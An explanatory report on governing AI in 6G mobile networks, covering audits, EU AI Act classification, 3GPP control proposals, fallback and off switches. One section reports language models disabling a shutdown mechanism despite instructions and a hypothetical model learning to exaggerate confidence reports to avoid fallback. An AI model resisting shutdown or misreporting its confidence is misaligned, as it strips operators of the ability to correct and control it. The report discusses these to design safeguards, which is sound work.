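NGMN wants every agent to have a provable identity that stays the same throughout its life, and permissions that expire when a task ends. For example, if Harry's robot requests a faster video link while walking his dog, a useful record would name Harry as the subscriber, the robot's agent as the source of the request and the network agent that carried it out. If the network agent passed part of the job to another company's agent, the record would need to name that agent too. 3GPP's February draft called for much less than this.

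**Access to the model.** The auditor needs to run the version in use on inputs she chooses, and to see the reward or instructions the vendor gave it. She doesn't necessarily need the weights, because the vendor could keep them secret by running the model on its own computers and returning the answers, although she would then need some proof that it was the same model as the one in use. For channel compression, a modem maker and a base station vendor would both have to take part. An operator that rents a language model would need the developer to keep the audited version available.

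An auditor could test whether a scheduler treats roaming visitors worse by simulating 200 busy cells twice, changing only which phones carry the visitor label. If the same phones in the same places average 12 Mbit/s as home subscribers and 9 as visitors, the label accounts for the difference. This kind of test works even if nobody can explain how the model makes decisions.

Rare behaviour takes far more tests to detect. If an agent does something harmful in one situation out of a thousand, the chance of missing it in n independent tests is 0.999ⁿ, and it takes about 3,000 tests to bring this below 5%. The tests also have to resemble the live network, which is difficult when the harmful situations are unusual. NGMN points out that a certified agent may no longer pass after it has learned and adapted, so the auditor might have to repeat all 3,000 tests.

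**Authority over several vendors.** An operator can write audit rights into contracts with its own suppliers, but it has no contract with the maker of the modem in a visitor's phone. The GSMA's security scheme covers competing vendors but relies on them to take part. A telecom regulator can give orders to operators in its own country but generally has much less power over the companies that write the operators' software. Investigating a fault between an encoder and a decoder would require records from both makers, and possibly from two operators in different countries.

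Detailed logs would show where people were and whom they contacted, which would make them attractive to hackers and governments. Vendors could train their models to do well on the auditor's scenarios, so the auditor would have to keep some of them secret. The cost of these checks would be hard to justify for a model that only predicts the best beam, because a bad prediction affects one phone for a fraction of a second. It seems sensible to start with AI that divides resources between people and agents that can change a live network unprompted.

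### The gaps that operators see

NGMN reviewed what standards bodies, industry groups and open-source projects were doing about AI agents for running networks. It listed twelve gaps, three of which bear directly on auditing:

- Nobody has a common framework for managing an agent's identity, permissions and safe operation across different parts of a network.
- Existing frameworks don't explain well enough how engineers should receive warnings from agents, or check, override and adjust their decisions.
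- Operators lack detailed methods for governing agents throughout their lives, including certification, testing, shared performance indicators and continuing checks after launch.

NGMN credits the TM Forum with some early work on certification and testing but says other standards bodies "have been mostly silent". It also finds gaps in the standards for auditing and explaining agents' decisions.

Five other gaps concern coordination. Standards bodies work too separately, agents from different vendors have no widely adopted common protocol, and no standard covers how agents share their view of a situation. Information models conflict, and agents have no neutral layer that translates each vendor's alarms and settings. The last four gaps are practical questions of how to control costs and reorganise staff, how to run agents on a large network, how many agents to use, and how to let network specialists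 build them without much programming.

NGMN describes these as perceived gaps and accepts that other organisations may already have closed some. Still, the list is fairly strong evidence of gaps, because it comes from companies that want agents and expect to save money with them. NGMN asks standards bodies to set up certification and make agents' actions auditable, and asks vendors to provide verifiable evidence of how their agents behave. NGMN doesn't write standards itself, so it depends on others to make these changes.

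NGMN suggests giving an agent more autonomy as it builds up a good record, much as companies do with new engineers, using measures such as the success rate of its changes. This could reproduce the problem of badly chosen targets. The controller that cut off five phones in a valley would have had an excellent record, and the operator would have given it more autonomy as a result. None of the twelve gaps concerns how subscribers or other outsiders could check an agent, perhaps unsurprisingly, since operators drew up the list for themselves.

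### When does EU law treat infrastructure AI as high-risk?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. AI in a regulated product, such as a lift or a piece of radio equipment, can be high-risk if it is a safety component and the product needs an outside body's approval before sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the Act to largely exclude network equipment from this rule. Approval that a product needs only because of radio spectrum or interference, with no effect on health and safety, no longer counts towards high-risk status.

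Annex III of the Act lists uses of AI that are high-risk in their own right. Point 2 covers AI intended as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), from May, explain how to apply it. For a mobile network, the steps are roughly these:

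1. Check that the AI helps to run infrastructure on the list. The draft's list of critical digital infrastructure includes internet exchange points, the domain name system, cloud computing, data centres, content delivery networks, and public communications networks and services. A public mobile network therefore belongs on it.
2. Find out whether an EU country has identified the operator as a "critical entity" under a separate directive on protecting essential services.
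3. Decide whether the AI is a safety component.
4. Check whether one of the Act's exceptions applies, for example because the AI only does a narrow procedural task. The law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* expects the exceptions to be of little use here, because a system that directly protects infrastructure is doing more than that.

Under the second step, if two operators buy the same AI and only one of them is a critical entity, only that operator's system is high-risk. The operator doesn't have to tell the vendor about its status, so the vendor may not know which rules its product has to meet. The European Commission suggests that vendors could meet the high-risk rules anyway, or that operators could demand this in their contracts without giving a reason.

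Most disputes will be about the third step. Since 27 July 2026, EU law has defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property. A component fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce such dangers. AI used solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, efficiency or convenience, with no bearing on safety, isn't a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

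The draft guidelines are narrower, covering only AI that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for instance by detecting dangerous faults, preventing or limiting damage, or supervising another safety system. They exclude AI that only optimises or informs, AI used solely for cybersecurity, and components designed solely to prevent non-physical harm, such as violations of rights. Whether a backup system would prevent the damage also matters.

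### The Commission's examples

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page collects examples from each sector.

| Sector | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Digital infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Handling trouble tickets, optimising a network, predicting its load |
| Electricity | Protecting the perimeter of a site; detecting anomalies to support decisions on load, grid stability or shutdown | Forecasting demand; warning a control centre of a likely outage |
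| Road traffic | Adjusting traffic lights | Analysing traffic flow without triggering changes that affect safety |
| Water | Sensing pressure in the water supply | None given |
| Gas | None given | Predicting when a pipeline needs maintenance |

The only high-risk example for digital infrastructure is a fire alarm, which protects a building rather than the service people use. Most of the AI in a mobile network is closer to the examples of optimisation and load prediction.

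Some of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile. An AI that detects anomalies in grid data is high-risk if it supports decisions about stability, but not if it flags them for a human operator to check. An AI that forecasts grid imbalances, perhaps every 15 minutes, is not high-risk either. The Commission accepts that a malfunction in this system could affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but sees no direct link between the system and potential harm.

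The examples are also inconsistent about AI that infrastructure can do without. The Commission says weak bridges can be managed without a system that recognises heavy objects on them, and treats the system as an extra safety measure, like an emergency button. But it gives the fact that roads can be managed without predictive maintenance AI as a reason not to classify that AI as high-risk. Recital 55, in the AI Act's introductory text, describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. Read literally, this would exclude an AI agent so deeply embedded in a 6G core that the network couldn't run without it.

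### An agent that reroutes traffic

If a critical entity runs a mobile network in which an AI agent moves calls and data from one link to another, the agent's classification depends on what it can affect and why the operator uses it.

| What the agent does | Likely classification |
|---|---|
| Suggests a new route, which an engineer can reject | Not high-risk |
| Reroutes video and other ordinary data, but can't touch emergency calls | Probably not high-risk |
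| Reroutes everything, including emergency calls, to relieve congestion | Disputed |
| Has the stated purpose of keeping emergency calls connected during failures | Probably high-risk |

The agent that reroutes everything is the hardest case. Suppose a fault makes it send emergency calls over a link with no spare capacity. Its provider would point out that the agent does optimisation, which the Commission lists as outside the scope, and that it protects no physical equipment. The harm would come indirectly, through a loss of service, and the caller might still get through over a rival's network. The provider might also cite the draft's exemption for a "mere conduit", a system that passively carries data without deciding on its content or destination. That argument is weaker because an agent that chooses routes is hardly passive.

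The argument for high-risk status starts with the July regulation, under which AI counts as high-risk if its failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. A person having a heart attack is clearly in danger if the call for an ambulance doesn't connect. In its road examples, the Commission also treats one traffic control system as high-risk partly because a malfunction could obstruct ambulances, and blocking the call for an ambulance seems at least as bad.

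The agent should probably be high-risk under the wording of the law. The regulation takes precedence over the guidelines. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively. The draft also predates the new definition. Consultation on it ran until 23 July, the day before the regulation was published, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page. The Commission could still revise the examples to match the new wording. Until it does, providers have a reason to describe an agent's purpose as optimisation and keep emergency calls out of the product description.

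The scheduler that neglects phones at the edge of the cell would almost certainly fall outside the high-risk rules, unless it cut people off from emergency services. Slow video doesn't endanger anyone, so the rules wouldn't apply even if everybody agreed that the scheduler was unfair.

### What high-risk status would change

The provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks, document how it works, check the quality of training data, build in logging, test accuracy and robustness, and make sure a person can stop it. Companies that supply the provider with models or components must agree in writing to give it the information and technical access it needs to comply, and the July regulation added fines for breaking this rule. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. A vendor that builds a high-risk agent on a rented language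 model would therefore have a legal right to some of the access an auditor would want.

The provider does most of the checking itself. For infrastructure AI under Annex III, the EU AI Act requires an internal assessment but no outside inspection before sale. National authorities can investigate later and demand documents, training data and, in some circumstances, source code. Unlike the telecom checks, these powers extend across several vendors at once, but they apply only to high-risk systems.

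People affected by infrastructure AI also have fewer rights than people affected by most other uses in Annex III. The Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI and requires some organisations to assess its effects on fundamental rights before using it, but it exempts critical infrastructure from both provisions. Infrastructure systems are also listed on national registers instead of the EU's public one. Lawmakers may have wanted to avoid giving saboteurs useful information, which is a fair reason to keep systems off a public register but a less convincing one for denying someone an explanation of why their service was bad.

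Providers of high-risk AI must report serious incidents, which under the Act include serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. If the rerouting agent isn't high-risk, its provider has no such duty under the Act, even if the agent takes down a national network. The operator would still have to report the outage under telecom or cybersecurity law, but the report might not identify the AI as the cause.

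### The dates after the postponement

The high-risk rules for Annex III were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The July regulation postponed them, mainly because the supporting standards and national authorities weren't ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for Annex III systems, including infrastructure AI |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products |
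| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

Other systems in service before these dates stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design later changes significantly. An operator that starts using an agent in November 2027 could therefore avoid rules that would apply to the same agent a month later. The Act treats a significant change much like a "substantial modification", meaning one that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Routine retraining may not qualify, so an AI could change a good deal over the years without coming under the rules. The exemption matters mostly for 5G, since the high-risk rules will already apply when 6G networks launch.

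Most of the standards that would help companies comply still don't exist. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated on 21 October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They had since published one harmonised standard, on quality management for AI providers, and were still developing the rest. Companies that follow a harmonised standard are legally presumed to comply with the requirements it covers.

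### Laws in other countries, and India's standards

Laws besides the AI Act also affect network AI. For example, EU rules from 2015 require operators to treat internet traffic equally, apart from reasonable traffic management, whether a person, a formula or a model manages the traffic. These rules would cover an AI that slowed one company's video app to favour another's, but probably not one that neglected users at the edges of cells.

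Telecom laws contain very little about AI, even though operators increasingly depend on it. *AI Regulation in Telecommunications* (Agarwal, Agarwal and Nene, 2025) compares telecom, cybersecurity, data protection and AI laws in ten countries and finds little coordination between the four areas. Most of the rules focus on older concerns such as unauthorised access and data breaches, with little on bias, decisions that nobody can explain, or models that become less accurate over time.

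The comparison covers the text of laws and policies, not how regulators use their powers. A law that never mentions AI can still apply to it. The US regulator could investigate AT&T's outage without a special rule for the automatic safeguard that disconnected everyone, and it could presumably have done the same if an AI agent had been responsible. The lack of any mention of AI matters more for problems that existing telecom law doesn't cover, such as a model that slowly becomes less accurate or gives some groups worse service without causing an outage.

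Agarwal and colleagues also compare AI with aviation, where investigators systematically collect and study incidents so that other companies can avoid repeating them. AI has no widespread, mandatory equivalent, and telecom rules tend to emphasise responding to incidents over collecting data to analyse later. If outage reports had to state whether an AI system made or recommended the change that caused the failure, regulators could at least count such cases and notice when several involved the same supplier.

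India has gone further than most countries in writing standards for this kind of AI. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the technical arm of its telecom department, published a standard for assessing the fairness of AI systems in 2023. An assessor first judges the risk of bias, then chooses fairness measures and sets thresholds for them, and finally tests the system in different scenarios. Companies can assess themselves or go to an independent assessor. The centre has also produced a standard on robustness, meaning how well an AI system keeps working when its inputs are noisy, unfamiliar or deliberately misleading. This one is specifically for telecom networks and digital infrastructure. (Avinash Agarwal, the lead author of the ten-country comparison, works for the same department, so he has an interest in the case for rules of this kind.)

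Both standards are voluntary, so a vendor can ignore them unless an operator or a government buyer makes them a condition of purchase. But they show that a national telecom body can write tests for how AI behaves without waiting for 3GPP or prescribing how to build a model. The fairness test would need some adapting for a base station, which has no record of a phone user's sex or religion. The assessor would have to compare groups that matter on a network, such as roaming visitors, people with cheap phones and people at the edge of a cell. If she left out the people at the edge, the retrained scheduler could still get a good fairness rating.

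## How could the AI be limited or switched off?

If an auditor finds that a scheduler underserves phones at the edge of a cell, someone needs to be able to stop the scheduler. In a mobile network, "switching off the AI" can mean at least five things, and different organisations control them.

| What stops | Who can stop it | What else stops working |
|---|---|---|
| One action, such as a planned change of route | The operator, through an engineer or an automatic check | Usually nothing |
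| One agent | The operator, or the company that runs the agent | The agent's unfinished tasks |
| One model, in every copy | The vendor or developer, often with each operator's help | Every function built on the model, possibly at several operators |
| All the AI in one network | The operator | Services that need AI, and any capacity the AI added |
| The network itself | The operator, or a government with power over it | Everything, including emergency calls |

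It's best to stop an action before it happens. An engineer can cancel a planned route change without harm, but once the change has gone through, restoring the old route won't bring back the calls that dropped.

When an operator stops an agent, the requests that agent has made to other agents may remain in effect. Suppose the operator's agent managing the passenger's video call has asked the app company's agent to lower the picture quality. If the operator then stops its agent, the picture may stay blurred until somebody cancels the request. The operator therefore needs a record of the requests each agent has made to others.

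How quickly a company can withdraw a model depends on where the model runs. If several operators rent a language model that runs on the developer's computers, the developer can stop it everywhere at once, whether or not the operators are ready. If a vendor has installed a model in 50,000 base stations, the vendor needs the operators to accept an update, and updating 2,000 base stations a night takes 25 nights.

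Shutting down the whole network would stop its AI too, but it would almost always do more harm than the fault. (Governments do order network shutdowns, usually during protests, elections or exams, for reasons unrelated to AI.)

### Six safeguards proposed for the 6G core

In February 2026, companies proposed ways to limit AI in the 6G core. The first draft of 3GPP's summary lists 15, none of which 3GPP had adopted. Six are especially relevant here.

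Jio Platforms, an Indian operator, proposed checking each AI agent's plan before the network carries it out. A separate function would compare the plan with 3GPP's standards and the operator's policies, and sign it cryptographically if it passed. Other network functions would reject any AI command without a valid signature. This should stop an agent that exceeds its permissions, but not one whose plan obeys every rule while pursuing a bad target, such as raising the average speed by dropping the slowest phones.

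Autonomy modes were the idea of three South Korean organisations: the operator LG Uplus, the research institute ETRI and Ewha Womans University. A control function would intercept each action that an agent requested and approve it, reject it or hold it for a person, depending on the mode the operator had chosen. If an agent wanted to move 10% of a region's traffic to another link, the modes might work like this:

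| Mode | What happens to the request |
|---|---|
| Manual | There is no request, because engineers make all changes themselves |
| Advisory | The control function holds it until an engineer approves it |
| Bounded autonomy | It goes ahead if it is within a limit, say 15% of traffic |
| Full autonomy | It goes ahead |

Advisory mode works only if engineers can assess requests as fast as the agents make them. If agents make 600 requests an hour and an engineer needs two minutes to assess each one, the operator needs 20 engineers on duty.

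A later draft of 3GPP's summary merges these modes with other companies' versions into six levels, from no AI to full autonomy. Some levels limit how freely the AI may act, while others limit where it operates, such as "local use" inside a single network function. AI inside one function might still act without anyone's approval, so choosing "local use" would not necessarily limit how freely it acts.

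Qualcomm proposed isolating agents from standard procedures to keep their mistakes from destabilising ordinary connections. Its design for the core would do this with the separate AI domain and tool adapter. The adapter can reject an invalid command, but the session function would process a valid one as usual, even if it was a mistake. Google proposed that an agent searching for tools should find only those it has permission to use.

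SK Telecom wanted each new AI function to start with a trial period in an "incubating" state, hidden from commercial traffic, where it would learn by monitoring the network. The AI would sort the settings it could change into low-impact and critical ones. Before it could change the critical settings, a separate validator would have to confirm that it adjusted the low-impact ones stably. One weakness is that the AI does the sorting, so it helps to set its own limits. Operators also can't learn much about how the function would interact with other controllers while it is hidden from live traffic.

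ETRI also proposed automatic fallback. The network would monitor whether it was fulfilling users' intents. If performance fell, or if the AI generated too much signalling, the network would update the model or return to conventional procedures. Jio suggested a simple version for AI that advises on routing messages within the core. Each prediction would expire after a set time, and the network would then use fixed rules unless it had a new prediction.

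China Telecom wanted operators to be able to run the core without AI. Its design had three levels: a baseline core, a core with AI inside individual functions, and a core that also had agents. An operator could go back to the baseline if needed.

### What survived the later meetings

In April, SA2 listed 18 proposals under operator control of AI, according to Kheirkhah's progress report. At its May meeting, it approved a text that merged 14 papers and contained three principles, with some notes still to resolve. In the July slides *Shaping the Future of Connectivity*, Kheirkhah (2026) describes operator control as a gate that every AI-driven action in the core must pass, whichever architecture 3GPP chooses. Operators could control a single network function, a domain or the whole network.

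| Safeguard | Proposer in February | Position by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Checking plans before execution | Jio Platforms | The gate keeps the general idea, with no mention of signatures |
| Autonomy modes | LG Uplus, ETRI, Ewha Womans University | Part of operator control |
| Isolating agents | Qualcomm | Under study as the separate AI domain |
| Trial period without live traffic | SK Telecom | Absent from Kheirkhah's summaries |
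| Automatic fallback | ETRI | Part of operator control |
| Core without AI | China Telecom | Part of operator control |

The May text is part of a study that 3GPP plans to finish in March 2027, so no vendor has to follow it yet. But ABI Research reports that participants at a meeting reached consensus on it, even though they couldn't agree on where to put the AI.

None of the three levels of control corresponds to a single model. If 12 network functions use copies of the same faulty model, the operator has to know which 12 they are and disable the AI in each. An inventory of which model runs where would solve this, and operators could demand one from their vendors without waiting for 3GPP. The gate also covers only the core, so it would not apply to AI in base stations or to the agents that already help operators run their 5G networks.

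Disabling the AI may also leave phones sending requests that only AI can interpret. In November 2025, a 3GPP draft left open how a network that isn't using AI should process an intent. The answer depends partly on how phones send intents. In February, Huawei, NTT DOCOMO, CATT and InterDigital all proposed that a phone could send an intent to supplement a regular request. If the passenger's phone sent her intent, a steady video call, with an ordinary request for a data connection, a core without AI could ignore the intent and still connect her. If her phone sent only the intent, the core couldn't process her request.

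### Fallback on the radio link

In the radio access network, fallback has to happen within a fraction of a second and at both ends of the link. Lin's proposal for 6G, which 3GPP has not adopted, describes how this could work for the neural receiver that needs fewer reference signals. The base station gives the phone a normal and a reduced reference-signal pattern in advance. While the reduced pattern is in use, the phone reports its confidence that it can still decode the data.

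Suppose the base station falls back after three medium reports in a row and returns to the reduced pattern after five high ones. For the passenger on the train, the steps might be these:

1. On open track, her phone reports high confidence and the base station uses the reduced pattern.
2. The train enters a cutting, and the phone sends three medium reports. After the third, the base station returns to the normal pattern. A single low report would have had the same effect immediately.
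3. The train leaves the cutting. The base station waits for five high reports in a row before it uses the reduced pattern again. Without this delay, the link could keep switching back and forth, like the cell that two rules kept putting to sleep and waking up.

The base station also falls back if its own monitoring detects a failure, or if the operator's management system withdraws the model. The phone can request a fallback but can't start one alone, because it and the base station would then differ on which signals carried data. Similarly, in a two-sided model, each company's equipment manages its own half, and the base station decides when to fall back.

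Lin calls this fallback deterministic because what both ends will return to, and when, is fixed in advance. That makes it easy to test. A laboratory could put phones in conditions unlike their training data and check that they reported low confidence, or declared the pattern invalid, within a time limit.

Falling back to the normal pattern reduces capacity, though. Suppose each short block of transmission has 14 time slots, of which the normal pattern uses two for reference signals and the reduced pattern uses one. Falling back leaves 12 slots for data instead of 13, a loss of nearly 8%. This hardly matters for one phone in a cutting, but if a phone maker has to withdraw a faulty AI model from millions of phones on the same day, busy cells everywhere lose some capacity at once.

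### Could an AI learn to avoid being switched off?

AI safety researchers have long worried that an AI might resist shutdown because it can't achieve its goal once it is off. They call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown. Most of this theory doesn't apply to a beam predictor because it has no concept of being switched off, but training can still produce an effect similar to resisting shutdown without any wish to survive.

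In Lin's design, the phone supplies the confidence reports that trigger fallback. Suppose the reduced pattern delivers 13 units of data when decoding works and none when it fails, while the normal pattern reliably delivers 12. The reduced pattern is better only if decoding works more than 12/13 of the time, or about 92%. A model rewarded for data delivered would gain nothing by exaggerating its confidence, because it would lose data whenever the true rate was below that threshold. But a model rewarded for time spent in AI mode, perhaps because the vendor wanted to advertise a high figure, would learn to always report high confidence. Lin would have vendors calibrate the reports on data the model hadn't trained on, which should expose the exaggeration.

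Interruptions can also distort what a controller learns. If engineers override a scheduler whenever a stadium empties, it might learn to avoid situations in which they intervene, without getting any better at handling crowds. Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed in 2016 that some reinforcement-learning methods are already unaffected by such interruptions and that others need only a small change. A vendor can therefore largely avoid the problem by choosing a suitable training method.

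Language-model agents are a more direct concern. In 2025, the AI safety group Palisade Research reported that several leading models sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task, even after being told not to interfere with it. They could do this because they had access to the mechanism. An agent that can change network settings should therefore not have permission to change its own autonomy mode or the software that enforces it. This precaution takes little effort and works whatever the reason for the agent's behaviour.

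### Does the fallback last?

A fallback that works when an operator introduces AI can fail a few years later, even if nobody has changed it. Suppose a network can carry 100 units of traffic without AI and 125 with it. Switching the AI off is harmless at a peak load of 90, but at 115 it leaves 15 units, or 13% of demand, unserved. If traffic grows 5% a year, the peak load will rise from 90 to about 115 in five years.

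| Years after launch | Peak load | Unserved if the AI is off |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | None |
| 2 | 99 | None |
| 3 | 104 | 4% |
| 5 | 115 | 13% |

The operator loses its fallback without ever deciding to, because it puts off buying new equipment when the AI makes room for more traffic, which is one of the main reasons to use AI. The load also varies during the day, so switching the AI off at 3 a.m. would still be harmless in the fifth year.

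The 13% may be an underestimate because phones that lose service add to the load by repeatedly trying to reconnect, as they did in the AT&T outage. On the other hand, much mobile traffic is video, which apps can send at lower quality when the network is busy.

Switching off a controller leaves its last settings in place. If an energy-saving AI has put half the radio carriers to sleep for the night and an engineer disables it at 3 a.m., they may stay asleep through the morning rush. A proper fallback has to stop the AI and restore known safe settings.

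**Staff lose the skills they need to take over.** The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Automation takes away the routine work through which people learn a system, then leaves them to take control when something unusual has gone wrong. The scale of a network makes this worse. If an AI changes 20,000 settings a day, and each of 50 engineers can safely change 40, the engineers can do a tenth of its work. Without the AI, they would have to run the network on fixed settings, which is possible but wastes capacity.

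For paired models, fallback relies on equipment that the operator doesn't own. If an operator disables a faulty decoder, every phone that uses it has to return to the conventional codebook. This works only if the phones still contain the codebook software and somebody has kept testing it. The switch also makes the phones' reports longer. If the AI had cut them to a fifth of their former length, that traffic would grow fivefold, possibly in a network already short of capacity.

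Emergency calls are somewhat better protected. Brown and Brown expect early 6G networks to reuse the existing 4G and 5G voice core for ordinary and emergency calls, so these calls would rely less on the new AI. But a caller's phone still needs a base station and, usually, a successful registration with the network. Emergency calls are a tiny share of traffic, so an overloaded network can carry all of them if it gives them priority. The priority rule must work without AI, and the operator has to test it with the AI off.

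### Keeping a switch that works

The most direct remedy is to keep spare capacity. In the fifth year, the operator would need equipment for another 15 units to serve everyone without AI. That equipment would be expensive and would do little while the AI was working. A cheaper plan is to reduce demand during a fallback. If video makes up 70 of the 115 units, cutting video traffic by about 21% saves the missing 15. Video quality would drop, but nobody would have to lose service.

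Regular drills would show whether the plan works. The operator could switch off the AI in one district for an hour, see what failed, and then switch it back on. A drill at 3 a.m. would succeed in every year of the example, so a drill in the busy hour is a better test, but it will give some subscribers worse service. Operators will be reluctant to do this, so a regulator might need to require drills, or at least exempt operators from penalties for poor service during drills. Drills would also give engineers practice and show them which settings to restore.

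An operator can switch off AI in stages if there is no emergency. It might start with the energy-saving controller, since turning every radio carrier back on adds capacity. It could then disable the other AI one region at a time, and stop if a region's network didn't work well enough without it.

Staging is even more useful when several operators use the same faulty model. Suppose a country has three operators, each with a peak load of 115 and a capacity of 125 with AI and 100 without it.

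| Operators with the AI off | Unserved by those operators | Spare capacity at the others |
|---|---|---|
| One | 15 | 20 |
| Two | 30 | 10 |
| Three | 45 | None |

If one operator switches off its model first, the other two can carry the traffic it can't handle, as long as its subscribers can roam onto their networks. The first operator can then repair or replace its model before the next one starts. If all three switch off on the same evening, 13% of the country's mobile demand goes unserved. But if the model is dropping emergency calls, the operators can't take turns. They would have to switch it off immediately and accept the lost service.

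### Who could order a shutdown?

Each operator can switch off the AI in its own network, but it can't make a rival wait its turn. A national regulator is the obvious coordinator, if the law gives it the power. Many existing emergency powers are too broad for this. US law, for example, lets the president close radio stations in a national emergency, and British law lets ministers have a network suspended to protect public safety or national security. Both powers apply to networks and weren't written to control the AI inside them.

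Governments have sometimes ordered several operators to remove one supplier's products. In July 2020, the British government announced that operators would have to remove all Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027. It sent legally binding instructions to 35 companies in October 2022. Operators could remove an AI model faster than masts and cabinets, but only if they had a replacement or could manage without it.

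Under the EU AI Act, one country's restriction on an AI system can extend to the rest of the EU. If a high-risk system endangers people and breaks the Act's rules, a national authority can order its provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. If the provider doesn't comply, the authority can restrict the system itself and notify the other EU countries. They must then restrict it too, unless one of them or the European Commission objects within three months. This process might work for a model that slowly gets worse, but it's far too slow for an outage.

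No authority can order operators worldwide to stop using a model. The ITU's constitution lets each country suspend international telecommunication services if it notifies the others, but this power again applies to the service, not the AI. The passenger's home operator can stop its own agents when she crosses the border. If the visited network's AI is at fault, her operator can only complain, steer her phone to a rival network or suspend the roaming agreement.

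A model's developer may have more practical power to switch it off than any regulator. If operators in 20 countries rent a model that runs on the developer's computers, the developer can cut them all off at once, and a government with authority over the developer can order it to do so. This power would be useful in a crisis, but it would also let one country disable part of another's network. An operator can protect itself by keeping a second model ready or running the model on its own computers, although both options make a worldwide withdrawal harder.

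### What Article 14 and Montana's law require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can disregard or reverse its output, and can interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties probably won't apply to most AI in mobile networks, because it won't count as high-risk.

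The "safe state" for an AI scheduler has to be a conventional scheduler that takes over, because a base station with no scheduler serves nobody. The AI Act mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but it doesn't require an operator to hold drills or keep enough capacity to run without the AI. A provider could therefore comply fully with Article 14 by supplying a stop button that the operator couldn't safely press at a peak load of 115.

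Montana's Right to Compute Act, which became law in April 2025, requires only a risk management policy for critical infrastructure that AI controls wholly or partly. It does not require a shutdown mechanism, although some descriptions of the Act say it does. An earlier version of the bill would have required the organisation using the AI to be able to disable it and return to human control within a reasonable time. Under the enacted text, the organisation has to develop a reasonable policy after it deploys the system, and has to consider recognised guidance in that policy, such as the AI risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A plan prepared under federal requirements is enough to comply.

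A sensible policy based on that guidance would probably include a way to switch the AI off, since the federal framework covers deactivating systems that don't work as intended. But a company that considered the guidance and chose something else might still comply.

The Act's main purpose is to limit government restrictions on computing. It requires any restriction on the lawful private use of computing resources to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. If a Montana agency ordered an operator to switch off its AI, the operator could try to challenge the order under this requirement. The agency might well win if lives were at risk, but the Act seems more likely to hinder an outside shutdown order than to help one.

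### A switch that attackers could use

A remote off switch gives attackers a target. In December 2015, hackers took over the remote controls of three Ukrainian electricity distributors and opened circuit breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. A single command that disabled AI across several networks would be an even more attractive target, particularly if the networks could no longer carry their peak load without the AI.

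Leaving out the off switch wouldn't make a network safe, because attackers can also disrupt it through the operator's ordinary systems. In December 2023, hackers with that kind of access wiped thousands of servers at Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest mobile operator, and about 24 million subscribers lost service. Operators manage their equipment remotely, so an intruder with that much access can already do more damage than they could by turning off the AI.

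Each operator can have its own switch for disabling the AI, so that no single command affects a whole country. The switch can be limited to restoring conventional operation, so that it can't turn off the network itself. Operators can require two people to approve its use and keep it on a separate system that AI agents can't reach. Two-person approval slows the response, so an operator might let one engineer disable the AI at a single site and require a second person for anything larger.

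The reserved capacity that lets an operator use the switch safely also makes the switch much less useful to an attacker. An attacker who triggers the fallback at a peak load of 90 achieves almost nothing, while the same attack at 115 leaves 13% of demand unserved.

Attackers might instead try to stop the switch from working, perhaps to keep an agent they had taken over running. The operator can guard against this by making the AI's permission to act expire every few minutes unless a control system renews it, much as Jio's routing predictions would expire. Blocking the renewals would then trigger the fallback. This is the better arrangement for an operator with capacity to spare. An operator that needs the AI to get through the evening peak has to weigh the risk of attackers keeping the AI running against the risk of them turning it off by blocking renewals.

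## Could 3GPP write alignment requirements into its specifications?

An operator can ask for an off switch when it buys AI for its network, but a vendor can refuse or charge extra. If 3GPP's 6G specifications required the switch, most vendors would build it. 3GPP could probably adopt several useful requirements like this, mostly about control and record-keeping. It almost certainly couldn't adopt one about an AI's goals, because nobody could test those from outside the equipment.

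### From a sentence to a working switch

Suppose 3GPP's members wanted to require that operators be able to disable AI in each network function without interrupting basic service. As Ngo and colleagues explain, 3GPP develops a feature in three overlapping stages: service requirements, architecture and protocols. After these stages, the requirement would still need several more steps before it affected a live network.

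1. SA1, the working group for services, adds the sentence to TS 22.270, the specification of what 6G should offer. In June 2026 the draft was just over 20% complete and contained 163 potential requirements.
2. SA2 decides which functions need a conventional mode, and what each one does with a request that only AI can fulfil.
3. Other groups define the messages. These might include a command that disables the AI and a reply telling a phone to send an ordinary request instead of an intent.
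4. Someone tests the equipment. 3GPP writes conformance tests for phones and base station radios but has no comparable set for core functions, where the new agents would run. Operators and security laboratories would have to do most of that testing.
5. Regional bodies such as ETSI in Europe and ATIS in the US turn the specifications into standards. Until then the specifications have "in themselves, no legal standing", according to a 3GPP statement quoted in IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *3GPP approves timelines for Release 21* (2026).
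6. Operators write the standards into purchase contracts, which makes them binding on vendors. A government can make them binding on operators through a law or a licence.

A requirement can be dropped partway through the process because a later group doesn't have time for it or too few companies are willing to do the work.

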